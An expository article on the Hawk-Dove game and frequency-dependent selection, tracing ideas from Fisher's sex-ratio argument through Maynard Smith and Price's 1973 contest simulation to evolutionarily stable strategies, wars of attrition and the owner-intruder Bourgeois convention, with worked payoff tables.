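# The Hawk-Dove game and frequency-dependent selection: why identical agents come to behave differently

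## The question, and the idea of rare-type advantage before 1973

The Hawk-Dove game is a mathematical model of a contest between two individuals over a resource, such as food, territory or a mate. Each behaves as either a Hawk, which fights until it wins or gets hurt, or a Dove, which displays and retreats if the other attacks. When an injury would do more harm than the resource would do good, an individual does best to fight a Dove and retreat from a Hawk. Biologists built the model in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Economists and computer scientists study a game with the same structure, called Chicken.

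The model also bears on the more general question of why identical agents come to behave differently. Suppose that two animals, equally strong and equally hungry, reach the same carcass at the same moment. Their identical incentives push them towards different behaviour, because if both fight, each would have done better to give way, and if both hold back, each would have done better to attack.

### Two birds and two bushes

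In a simple case without fighting, two identical birds each choose between a rich bush with six berries and a poor bush with four. If they choose the same bush, they share its berries equally. The table shows how many berries one bird gets for each combination of choices.

| | Other bird at the rich bush | Other bird at the poor bush |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the rich bush | 3 | 6 |
| Go to the poor bush | 4 | 2 |

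This is a game in the technical sense because it has players, a set of strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. It is symmetric because the payoffs depend only on what the birds do, not on which bird does it, so one table gives the payoffs for both.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. If one bird goes to the rich bush and the other to the poor one, they are in equilibrium, because the first would drop from six berries to two by switching and the second would drop from four to three. There are two such equilibria, one for each way of assigning the birds to the bushes. Both consist of pure strategies, meaning each bird takes one action with certainty.

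A bird can also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the other bird goes to the rich bush with probability p, going to the rich bush yields 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p berries on average, and going to the poor bush yields 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. The two are equal, at 3.6 berries, when p = 4/5. If both birds choose the rich bush with this probability, neither can gain by changing its own strategy, so this too is an equilibrium.

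The mathematician John Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, and that at least one equilibrium respects whatever symmetries the game has. In a symmetric game, that means an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. Identical agents can therefore share an equilibrium strategy, but they may still behave differently if that strategy is random. The only strategy that the two birds can stably share is a random one, and it sends them to different bushes about one time in three.

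Symmetry causes this difficulty in anti-coordination games, in which each player wants to do something different from the other. The bush game and the Hawk-Dove game are both of this kind. Two exact copies that saw exactly the same things and could not randomise would go to the same bush every time, which is not an equilibrium because either could do better by switching. In some other symmetric games, identical players can settle on the same action. In one of Nash's own small examples, two players earn 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they do not, so both choosing the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second.

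### Mixing, fixed types and opposite roles

Identical agents can differ in three ways that are easy to confuse. First, every bird in a flock may randomise with the same odds, visiting the rich bush on average four mornings out of five. Second, the flock may divide into fixed types, with 80 per cent of the birds always visiting the rich bush and 20 per cent always the poor one. Biologists call such a population polymorphic. Third, the members of a pair may take opposite roles, one keeping to the rich bush and the other to the poor one. Game theorists call this an asymmetric equilibrium, because the players use different strategies in a symmetric game.

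A population whose members all randomise in the same way has the same mathematical description as one divided into fixed types. John Nash saw this in his 1950 doctoral thesis, in a passage he never published elsewhere. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces it. Nash imagined large populations from which chance draws the players of each round. The players need not understand the game or reason about it, and only gather experience of which actions do well. The shares of the population that take each action then obey the same equations as the probabilities in a mixed strategy, which Nash called the "mass action" interpretation. At the Nobel seminar recorded in the same publication, the economist Reinhard Selten remarked that textbooks had missed this interpretation and treated mixed strategies as conscious randomising, whereas in biology the population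 reading was natural from the start.

In either case, an observer who counts the birds on a single morning will see about 80 per cent of them at the rich bush. To tell the two cases apart, she would have to mark the birds and follow them for several days.

When birds randomise independently, or when chance pairs up birds of fixed types, both members of a pair end up at the same bush 68 per cent of the time, and the average bird eats 3.6 berries. Two birds with settled, opposite roles never go to the same bush, and they eat five berries on average. One gets six and the other four, so both do better than 3.6. The payoffs are the same for both birds, so they do not determine which one gets six. That has to depend on something else, such as who arrived first or what happened the day before.

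### When it pays to be rare

In biology the payoff is fitness, roughly the expected number of an individual's surviving offspring. Types with above-average fitness make up a larger share of the next generation. A strategy can be an inherited behaviour, so no animal has to choose one.

Selection is frequency-dependent when the fitness of a type depends on how common that type is. It is positive when a type does better the more common it is. Warning colours are the usual example, because predators learn to avoid colour patterns they meet often, and an unfamiliar pattern gives its bearer little protection. Positive frequency dependence tends to remove variety, because whichever type is already common becomes more common. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, define negative frequency-dependent selection as a fall in fitness per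 individual as relative abundance rises, which lets rare types increase and stops common ones from excluding the rest.

In the flock with fixed types, when half the birds are rich-bush birds, they average 4.5 berries against 3 for the others. If birds leave offspring in proportion to the berries they eat, the rich-bush share grows. At 90 per cent, rich-bush birds average only 3.3 berries against 3.8, and their share shrinks. The share settles at 80 per cent, whether it starts above or below that level. A type is "rare" here when its share is below the equilibrium, so rich-bush birds still have the advantage at 70 per cent, even though they are a clear majority.

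Field biologists have found the same pattern in several settings. Song thrushes hunting the snail *Cepaea nemoralis* form a mental image of the most common shell colour and overlook the others until one of those becomes common. Many plants cannot fertilise one another if they share a certain gene variant, so pollen with a rare variant can fertilise more plants. Brisson (2018) discusses both cases in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, a review written mainly to criticise biologists for applying the term too freely.

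The complaint is fair, because a type can thrive while it is rare for reasons other than its rarity. A new influenza strain spreads fast because few people have immunity to it, and it would spread just as fast if no other strain were around, in which case its frequency would be 100 per cent. Crowding can also mislead, since a type that suffers from its own absolute numbers need not suffer from its share of the population. Two types can also persist side by side because each is better in its own habitat. Brisson gives the example of a habitat with room for 10 individuals of one type and 100,000 of another. In a population of 10 and 90, the common type grows quickly while the rare one has no room left to grow. Differences in ability explain that kind of coexistence, but among agents with the same abilities the advantage has to come from rarity itself.

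A fixed type does not have to be genetic either. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, argue that what makes an individual one type or another, whether genes or diet or temperature during growth, is a separate question from what keeps several types in existence. They also argue that we must specify what a type is rare in relation to. In many damselflies, some females are coloured like males. If this colouring works by deceiving males, which spares the females long and risky matings, its success depends on the ratio of mimics to real males. If males instead learn to look for whichever female colour they meet most often, the resemblance to males doesn't matter, and success depends only on the proportions of the colours among females.

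### The sex ratio

The best-known argument of this form before 1973 explains why most species produce about as many males as females. The geneticist Ronald Fisher gave it in a few sentences in 1930, and the biologist William Hamilton spelled it out step by step in a paper on cases where it fails (Hamilton 1967).

Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and every female has four children. The females have 320 children in total. Every child has one father, so the males also have 320 children in total, or 16 each on average. A mother who bears four sons into this population can expect 64 grandchildren, while a mother who bears four daughters can expect 16.

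| Males among 100 adults | Children per male | Children per female | Grandchildren through four sons | Grandchildren through four daughters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 80 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Any inherited tendency to bear sons therefore spreads while males are scarce. As it spreads, males become more common and the advantage shrinks, until it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If males are in excess, a tendency to bear daughters spreads in the same way. The ratio becomes equal without any parent aiming for it. Hamilton observed that a parent who could choose would do best to have only children of whichever sex was currently in the minority. He noted that an earlier writer had called inherited sex ratios "strategies", in the sense of an individual's play against the rest of the population.

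When half of all offspring are sons, every mother has 16 grandchildren whatever mixture she bears. The argument therefore determines only the population's overall sex ratio, not how individual mothers contribute to it. Every mother might bear sons and daughters with equal chances, or half might bear only sons and half only daughters. Some fungus gnats come close to the second pattern. According to Hamilton, their broods are almost entirely of one sex, and a simple mechanism of inheritance probably keeps son-bearing and daughter-bearing mothers equally numerous.

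The result depends on two conditions. The first is that sons and daughters take equal effort to raise, because selection equalises the total effort that parents spend on each sex. If a son takes twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, the balance lies at one son for every two daughters. The second is that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton considered insects whose young mate where they hatch, before the females fly off. If n mothers share each hatching site, the unbeatable share of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which is one quarter for two mothers and close to one half for many. A lone mother needs only enough sons to fertilise their sisters. Counts from bark beetles fit this well. In a species that mates among siblings, only 21 of 196 beetles were male, compared with 26 of 58 in a related species that pairs off in new burrows.

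Darwin gave the essence of the argument usually credited to Fisher in the first edition of *Descent of Man* (1871), according to Osborne's *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* (1996). Michael Bulmer had pointed this out two years before Osborne. Darwin removed the passage from the second edition and wrote that it was safer to leave the problem to the future. Fisher quoted only that later text. Osborne searched Darwin's correspondence for his reason for removing the passage but found none.

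### The good of the species

A breeder who wanted the most offspring would choose more females than males. The 100 adults in the example have 320 children when 80 of them are female, but only 200 when the sexes are equal in number. An article in Plus, a mathematics magazine, notes that the equal ratio is stable, even though a population whose members all bore more daughters would probably do better. Such a population could not stay that way, because any member that bore more sons would gain.

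Selection can even destroy a population. Hamilton worked out what would happen if a mutation made sperm carrying the Y chromosome always reach the egg first. A male with the mutation has only sons, and they all carry it. If mating is random, each female has two offspring, and one in 1,000 males carries the mutation at the start, fewer than one female is left by the fifteenth generation.

Yet biologists of the time generally thought that animals hold back in fights because restraint benefits the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, published by Maynard Smith and Price in 1973, describes male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer that crash antlers furiously but do not strike when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx has horns that point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. The paper cites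 the zoologist Julian Huxley, who had argued that without such conventions many animals would be injured and the species would be less likely to survive.

It is hard to see how this restraint could last. In a population of snakes that only wrestle, a mutant that bites would win its contests, get more matings and leave more offspring than its neighbours, and some of those offspring would bite too. Biters would spread even though the species would be better off without them. The benefit to the species could preserve restraint only if groups of restrained animals outlasted or outbred groups with biters fast enough to make up for the biters' gains within each group. This is group selection, and migration easily undermines it. Hamilton had made the same objection about sex ratios. Even if males only occasionally wandered into groups with a surplus of females, they would father so many young there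 that the tendency to bear sons would spread.

Maynard Smith and Price thought group selection was effective only in rather special circumstances, too special to explain restraint in so many species. If they were right, holding back must benefit the individual that does it. One possible reason is that a biting snake does well among wrestlers but meets other biters more often as its kind spreads. To find out which behavior would last under selection on individuals, they looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. They traced the idea partly to game theory and partly to the work of Hamilton and the ecologist Robert MacArthur on the sex ratio.

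## The Hawk-Dove game and its mixed equilibrium, 1973 to 1976

George Price worked on limited fighting before Maynard Smith did. In 1968 he submitted a manuscript on antlers and combat to *Nature*, according to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023). The manuscript's central idea, that an animal should fight gently but hit back if attacked, seems to have come from Cold War theories of deterrence. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023), Maynard Smith refereed the manuscript and wrote a favourable report suggesting cuts, Price put it aside, and Maynard Smith began to work on the subject himself. Their joint 1973 paper tested Price's idea with a computer simulation.

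### Five ways to fight

Maynard Smith and Price modelled a fight as a series of alternating moves. At each move an animal could retreat and lose, use dangerous tactics, or use conventional tactics, which seldom cause injury. Every dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreated. All the contestants had the same fighting ability and differed only in the rule they followed.

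There were five rules. A Mouse fought conventionally, never using dangerous tactics, and fled as soon as its opponent used them. A Hawk used only dangerous tactics and continued until it won or was seriously injured. A Bully attacked opponents that fought conventionally, but stopped when attacked and fled if attacked again. A Retaliator fought conventionally until its opponent attacked, and then hit back. A Prober-Retaliator did the same, except that about one time in twenty it attacked unprovoked, and it kept attacking if the opponent didn't hit back.

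The computer simulated 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings. A win earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100 and each scratch lost 2. A contestant without a serious injury could also earn up to 20 points for the time and energy it saved in a short contest. Retreating unhurt carried no penalty, because the animal would have other chances to mate. Each row of the table shows the five strategies' average scores against one kind of opponent.

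| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

If nearly all of a population plays one strategy, nearly every opponent plays it too, so a single row gives everyone's payoffs. Among Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5, because in each fight one animal gains 60 and the other loses 100. A Mouse averages 19.5 there by leaving at once. Mice and Bullies would therefore spread among Hawks, so Hawk is not stable. Mouse is not stable either, since Hawks and Bullies earn 80 from every Mouse they meet. Among Retaliators, no other strategy earns more than the 29.0 that Retaliators earn from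 one another. A Hawk there averages −18.1, because its opponents hit back.

Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was evolutionarily stable, and that selection on individuals could therefore explain limited fighting without appeal to the good of the species. They expected a real population to consist mainly of Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, depending on how many Mice there were. Probing gains 27.7 points against a Mouse and loses 2.1 against a Retaliator, so it brings a net gain once Mice make up more than about 7 per cent of the population. Some animals will always behave like Mice because they are young, old, ill or already hurt, rather than because of their genes.

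The result depended on the numbers, though Maynard Smith and Price thought that only large changes to them would overturn it. If a single dangerous move caused serious injury nine times in ten, the animal that struck first would usually win, and Hawk would become stable. Hawk would also do best if the payoff for retreating unhurt were as low as the payoff for serious injury, as in a species where each animal fights only once in its life and its whole reproductive success depends on the outcome.

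### When a strategy counts as stable

Classical game theory assumes that each player works out what a reasonable opponent would do. Maynard Smith dropped that assumption for animals. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, he said an animal is "probably as thick as two planks". Animals don't need to reason about their opponents because natural selection favors strategies that leave more offspring. Measuring payoffs in offspring also puts them on a single scale, which is hard to do for people's money, injuries and deaths.

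The 1973 paper defines an evolutionarily stable strategy by two conditions. Write E(A, B) for the average payoff to an individual that plays A against an opponent that plays B. A strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

To see where the conditions come from, suppose that a small share q of the population plays J and the rest play I. The average advantage of an I-player over a J-player is

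(1 − q)[E(I, I) − E(J, I)] + q[E(I, J) − E(J, J)].

While q is small, the second bracket matters only if the first is zero. If the first bracket is positive, J dies out. If it is zero, J does as well as I against the common type, and J's numbers can drift upwards by chance until J-players regularly meet each other. I then resists invasion only if it does better against J than J does against itself.

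Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium strategy, because nobody can gain by departing from it when everyone else plays it, but the second condition makes an ESS more demanding. A strategy is stable only relative to a list of alternatives, and a behaviour not on the list might still invade. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, added that a game can have several ESSs, in which case a population's starting composition determines which one it reaches. In an appendix, John Haigh showed that a game with two pure strategies always has an ESS, but that one with three or more may have none. When Maynard Smith simulated a population playing a game without an ESS, the population's composition cycled.

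Strictly applied, this definition excludes Retaliator. Retaliators and Mice never attack each other or their own kind, so all four pairings give a payoff of 29.0. These ties make both conditions fail. Mice can therefore become more common among Retaliators by chance. In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) modelled this process with equations for the changing shares of the five types. A population of Retaliators with some Mice can still repel the other strategies. But if Mice drift past a critical share, Hawks, Bullies or Prober-Retaliators can invade, and the population may go through a whole cycle before it returns to Retaliators.

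Maynard Smith and Price had missed a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) credited its discovery to Gale and Eaves, who had pointed it out the year before. The averages in the table confirm that the mixture is stable. When about 58 per cent of the population are Hawks and the rest Bullies, both types earn 20.4. A Mouse in that population would earn 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade.

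Animals of the same kind, with the same weapons and the same things to fight over, could therefore end up either peaceful or violent, depending on how their ancestors behaved. Maynard Smith and Parker did not find this surprising, noting that ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos have evolved quite different ways of moving fast across open plains.

The violent outcome depends on a detail of the simulation. A Retaliator earns only 57.1 from a Bully, while a Hawk earns 74.6, because the Retaliator waits for the Bully to attack first. Schuster and colleagues used simplified payoffs in which Retaliators do exactly as well as Hawks against Hawks and Bullies. With those payoffs, the mixture fails the second ESS condition, and Retaliators can take over.

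### The plain game

If the 1973 table is reduced to Hawks and Mice, the population loses the Retaliators' restraint and no longer settles on a single type, because whichever type is rare does better. A Hawk among Mice earns 80 while the Mice earn 29, and a Mouse among Hawks earns 19.5 while the Hawks lose 19.5.

This is essentially the Hawk-Dove game, with the Mouse as the Dove. Maynard Smith recalled in the 1997 interview that he invented the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when people often spoke of hawks and doves. Many writers have attributed it to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that this is not strictly correct. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* dates its introduction to the 1976 paper by Maynard Smith and Parker, who reduced the long exchange of moves to a single choice between escalating and displaying.

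Winning adds V to an animal's payoff, and an injury subtracts C. (Maynard Smith and Parker wrote D instead of C, but C is now usual.) The table shows the payoff to the animal on the left, with the values for V = 4 and C = 10.

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Two Hawks fight until one is injured, so each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole resource and the Dove leaves uninjured with nothing. Two Doves display until one gives up, and each has an even chance of winning. The model ignores the time they spend displaying. Payoffs are changes in the expected number of offspring, added to the number the animal would have had without the contest, so a negative payoff only means that the contest leaves the animal worse off.

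Suppose that a share x of the population plays Hawk and that animals meet at random. The average payoffs are then

- Hawk: x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V
- Dove: (1 − x)V/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives Hawk's advantage over Dove, (V − Cx)/2. Playing Hawk instead of Dove raises the chance of winning by one half against any opponent, from a half to certainty against a Dove and from zero to a half against a Hawk, which adds V/2 to the average payoff. But a Hawk also has a one-half chance of injury whenever its opponent is a Hawk, which subtracts Cx/2 on average. This loss grows with the proportion of Hawks while the gain stays constant, and the two are equal when x = V/C.

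| Share of Hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| Almost 100% | −3 | 0 | −3 |

At 20 per cent Hawks, a Hawk averages 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.6 and a Dove 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so Hawks increase. At 70 per cent, Hawks do worse than Doves and decrease. The two do equally well only when the proportion of Hawks is V/C, which is 40 per cent here. This is negative frequency-dependent selection among animals with the same strength and needs.

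The ESS conditions give the same answer when individuals can randomise. Let I be the strategy of playing Hawk with probability P = V/C. Against I, playing Hawk and playing Dove both earn 1.2, so any mixture of them does too. Every alternative therefore ties with I, and the second condition has to settle the matter. If J plays Hawk with some other probability Q, then

E(I, J) − E(J, J) = (P − Q)(V − CQ)/2 = (C/2)(P − Q)².

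The square is positive whenever P and Q differ, so I is an ESS. On average, I earns 2.8 against a Dove, where another Dove would earn 2, and loses 1.2 against a Hawk, where another Hawk would lose 3. A rare mutant of either kind has no disadvantage at first, but it falls behind once it is common enough to meet its own kind.

The 40 per cent mixture fails the stricter test of stability in *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026), which requires a strategy to remain a best reply when the make-up of the population changes slightly. At 41 per cent Hawks, pure Dove does better than the mixture, and at 39 per cent pure Hawk does better. The mixture is still evolutionarily stable, because Dove's advantage when there are slightly too many Hawks brings the population back to 40 per cent. But an individual gains nothing by randomising in the right proportions when others already do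 so, and could do better with a fixed action when they don't.

### When the prize outweighs the injury

If V is larger than C, Hawk's advantage (V − Cx)/2 stays positive even when everyone is a Hawk. With V = 12 and C = 10, a Hawk earns 1 against a Hawk and 12 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 6 against a Dove. Hawk is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so the whole population plays it and identical animals behave identically. Doves now do worse than Hawks even when Doves are rare.

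*Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* identifies this case with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. The other case, with C larger than V, corresponds to the game economists call Chicken. The same two actions can therefore produce two different games, and the incentives lead players to choose different actions only in Chicken.

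Animals do fight to the death when a single contest matters more than anything that might come after it. Leimar and McNamara give the example of young honeybee queens, which fight until one is dead, even though they are probably relatives. At most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and in a comparison across species, injuries were worse where fewer females emerge in each fig.

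Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's future prospects explain dangerous fighting better than the threat of retaliation does, which changes the lesson of the 1973 paper. The plain game contains no Retaliators, yet fights are still uncommon if the harm from injury (C) is much greater than the value of the resource (V). A fight needs two Hawks, so at equilibrium fights make up a share (V/C)² of contests, or 16 per cent in the example. The University of Florida's teaching notes, *The Hawk-Dove Game*, present this as an explanation of "limited war" among animals. The explanation is weaker when V is close to C. At V = 9 and C = 10, about four contests in five would end in a fight.

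### What the balance costs

In every contest one of the two animals gets the resource, so the average gain is always V/2. The only thing that can reduce it is injury, which occurs when two Hawks meet. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) separates the payoffs in this way, into a constant benefit and a cost that grows with the square of the Hawk share. The population's average payoff is therefore

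V/2 − Cx²/2.

The average payoff is highest when everyone plays Dove (x = 0), at V/2, or 2 in the example. At the equilibrium x = V/C, fighting reduces it by 40 per cent to (V/2)(1 − V/C), or 1.2.

An all-Dove population fails for the same reason as the population of wrestling snakes. Each Dove earns 2, but a single Hawk among them earns 4. Its descendants spread, and the average payoff falls to 1.8 by the time Hawks make up a fifth of the population. Hawks still earn 2.6 at that point, more than the current average and more than the original Doves earned, so selection continues to favour them. Their advantage disappears only when they reach 40 per cent of the population, where Hawks and Doves earn the same amount, which is less than the original Doves earned.

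The same formula shows that a more valuable resource can lower the average payoff, because it increases the share of Hawks. With C fixed at 10, the average payoff rises from 1.2 at V = 4 to 1.25 at V = 5, then drops to 0.8 at V = 8 and reaches zero at V = 10. More harmful weapons, by contrast, raise the average payoff. If C doubles to 20 while V stays at 4, the Hawk share halves to 20 per cent and only one contest in 25 becomes a fight. The average payoff rises to 1.6 because injuries are only a quarter as frequent, though each is twice as bad.

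### What "40 per cent Hawk" can mean

As with the birds at the two bushes, the equilibrium does not determine which animals play Hawk. Each animal may play Hawk in 40 per cent of its contests, or 40 per cent of the animals may be Hawks for life. Maynard Smith and Parker mentioned both possibilities. Animals that each play a random mix of Hawk and Dove could all be genetically identical, whereas lifelong Hawks and Doves would have different genes.

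Individual lives would differ greatly between these two populations. A lifelong Hawk wins 80 per cent of its contests and is injured in the other 20 per cent, while a lifelong Dove wins only 30 per cent but is never injured. An animal that randomises wins half its contests and is injured in 8 per cent of them. All three have an average payoff of 1.2 per contest, so selection has no difference in payoff to act on. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) distinguishes the two populations only by adding chance effects to the standard theory.

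If animals inherit only pure strategies, a mixture can exist only as a population in which different animals play different strategies. In a sexual population, the genetics may not allow exactly the ESS proportions. Maynard Smith and Parker could not prove a general result for this case, but their simulations suggested that a population gets as close to the ESS as its genetic system allows.

### Contests of endurance

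Maynard Smith and Price had already found the same pair of possibilities in 1973, in a different model called the war of attrition. It describes contests in which the animals cannot seriously injure each other and the one that persists longer wins. Costs build up gradually for both contestants, whereas a fight in the plain Hawk-Dove game injures one animal all at once. Each animal has a limit m, the highest cost it will bear. The one with the higher limit wins V, and both incur a cost equal to the lower limit, since the contest ends when the loser leaves.

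No single limit is stable. If every animal has the same limit, a mutant that holds out a moment longer wins every contest for almost no extra cost. Raising the limit does not cure this. Once it exceeds V/2, the average contest costs more than it brings in, and a mutant that gives up immediately does better. Maynard Smith's 1974 paper works out the stable strategy in detail. It is to choose m at random from the distribution

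p(m) = (1/V) exp(−m/V),

in which short persistence is common and very long persistence rare.

An animal that follows this rule has the same chance of giving up in each moment, however long the contest has lasted. If its opponent follows the same rule, holding out long enough to incur a small extra cost d gives the animal a d/V chance of winning a prize worth V. The expected gain is therefore d, which equals the cost of waiting. Since this is true at every moment, no limit does better than any other.

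It also means that the average payoff is zero. With V = 4, an animal wins half its contests, so it gains an average of 2 per contest and loses an average of 2 in time and energy. Maynard Smith explained that such a population need not starve, because V is the difference between winning a food item or territory and having to look for another, rather than its whole worth. The group would still do much better if all its members kept their displays very short.

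The 1973 paper concluded that either animals differ genetically in their persistence or each animal varies its persistence from one contest to the next. Maynard Smith wrote the following year that "no behaviourally uniform population can be stable". He found some support in an earlier study of Siamese fighting fish, whose contests varied greatly in length.

Variation can also arise when animals have more than two actions to choose from. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a game in which each animal chooses how far to escalate, and so how large a risk of injury to accept. When C is larger than V, the stable outcome is again a spread of choices. For V = 4 and C = 10, their formula implies that animals accept an average injury risk of 29 per cent, out of a maximum of 50 per cent. When V is larger than C, they all escalate to the limit.

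All these mixtures waste part of the prize because the contestants cannot tell in advance which of them should give way. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) also lists the game's two asymmetric equilibria, with one Hawk and one Dove. If each animal took each role half the time, it would average V/2, as much as in a population of Doves, and a rare Hawk could not exploit the arrangement. Maynard Smith observed that rational players would toss a coin and let the loser retreat. Animals could do the same only if both could observe some cue, such as which of them arrived first.

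## Roles and conventions: how a meaningless difference settles a contest, 1974 to 2006

Two animals competing for a resource nearly always differ in some way that both can see. Maynard Smith and Parker sorted these differences into three kinds. In a payoff asymmetry, one contestant has more to gain by winning. For example, a territory owner that has built a nest and settled its boundaries with the neighbours loses more by leaving than a newcomer does. In an asymmetry of fighting ability, one contestant is more likely to win a fight because it is bigger, better armed or better placed. An uncorrelated asymmetry affects neither the payoffs nor the chances of winning a fight.

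They doubted that any real difference between contestants is completely without effect, though the difference between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer may come close. They studied the idea to meet the possible objection that differences between contestants are often too small to explain why one gives way without a fight. If a difference with no effect at all can settle a contest, the size of the difference does not matter.

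### Owner and intruder

Suppose that in every contest one animal, the owner, reaches the resource before the other, the intruder. Both know which came first, and arriving first brings no advantage in a fight. A strategy must now specify what to do in each role. Hawk and Dove ignore the roles. Bourgeois plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, and anti-Bourgeois does the reverse. Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that the genes for these strategies don't influence which role an animal gets, so any animal may be in either. In the table, each animal is the owner in half its contests, with V = 4 and C = 10 as before. The "40% mix" is the old stable strategy of playing Hawk at random in 40 per cent of contests.

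| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against 40% mix | Against Bourgeois | Against anti-Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% mix | −1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 2 |

A Hawk averages 0.5 against Bourgeois opponents. Half the time the opponent is the owner and fights, which gives the Hawk −3 on average, and half the time the opponent is the intruder and retreats, which gives the Hawk 4. A Dove averages 1, because it gets nothing from owners and 2 from sharing evenly with intruders. Two Bourgeois animals never fight. The owner takes 4 and the intruder gets nothing, so each averages 2 over many contests. No other strategy in the table earns as much against Bourgeois, so Bourgeois meets the first ESS condition.

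Bourgeois can invade and replace the 40 per cent mix. Every strategy, including Bourgeois and the mix itself, earns 1.2 against the mix, so the first ESS condition gives a tie. The second condition requires the mix to do better against Bourgeois than Bourgeois does against itself, but the mix earns 0.8 and Bourgeois earns 2. When a share s of the population plays Bourgeois and the rest play the mix, Bourgeois earns 1.2s more than the mix, so its lead is tiny at first and grows as it spreads.

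A Bourgeois population avoids all the losses to injury that the mixed population suffers, and unlike a population of Doves, it can resist invasion by Hawks. Its members can all have the same genes and follow the same rule, yet in every contest one plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. An observer who watched one animal at a time, without knowing which was the owner, would see each play Hawk about half the time and might think the choice was random. Watching both animals in each contest would show that it wasn't, because they would never both play Hawk.

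Maynard Smith had already found the same effect in 1974 in the war of attrition, the contest of endurance. If both animals can tell which role each of them has, then in a stable population animals persist in one role, prepared to bear a cost greater than V, and give up immediately in the other. Because contests then have no cost, the average payoff rises from zero to V/2, or 2 in the example.

### The opposite convention

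Nothing in these payoffs favours owners. Anti-Bourgeois animals earn 2 from one another, as Bourgeois animals do, and resist Hawks and Doves just as effectively. Any other visible difference could replace ownership. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, point out that a rule by which the animal facing the sun retreats would settle contests just as well.

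The two conventions do badly against each other. When a Bourgeois owner meets an anti-Bourgeois intruder, both play Hawk, and when the roles are reversed both play Dove, for an average payoff of −0.5. If a share s of the population is Bourgeois and the rest anti-Bourgeois, the average payoff to Bourgeois is higher by 2.5(2s − 1), so Bourgeois spreads when s is above one half and declines when s is below it. This is positive frequency dependence, as with warning colours, although in the underlying contest Hawk and Dove each still do better when rare. A population that starts from the 40 per cent mix could end up with either convention.

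Real differences between contestants only partly break this tie. Maynard Smith and Parker called the outcome "common-sense" when the stronger contestant, or the one with more to gain, wins by convention, and "paradoxical" when the other one does. A paradoxical convention can be stable. Suppose the stronger animal always gives way, though it would win 60 per cent of fights. If it breaks the convention and fights, it averages 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, less than the zero it gets by leaving. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would average 1.2 and should fight. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gives the general threshold as C/(V + C), or about 71 per cent here. He calls the paradoxical outcome absurd for differences in strength, and shows that it disappears when the stronger animal is nearly sure to win.

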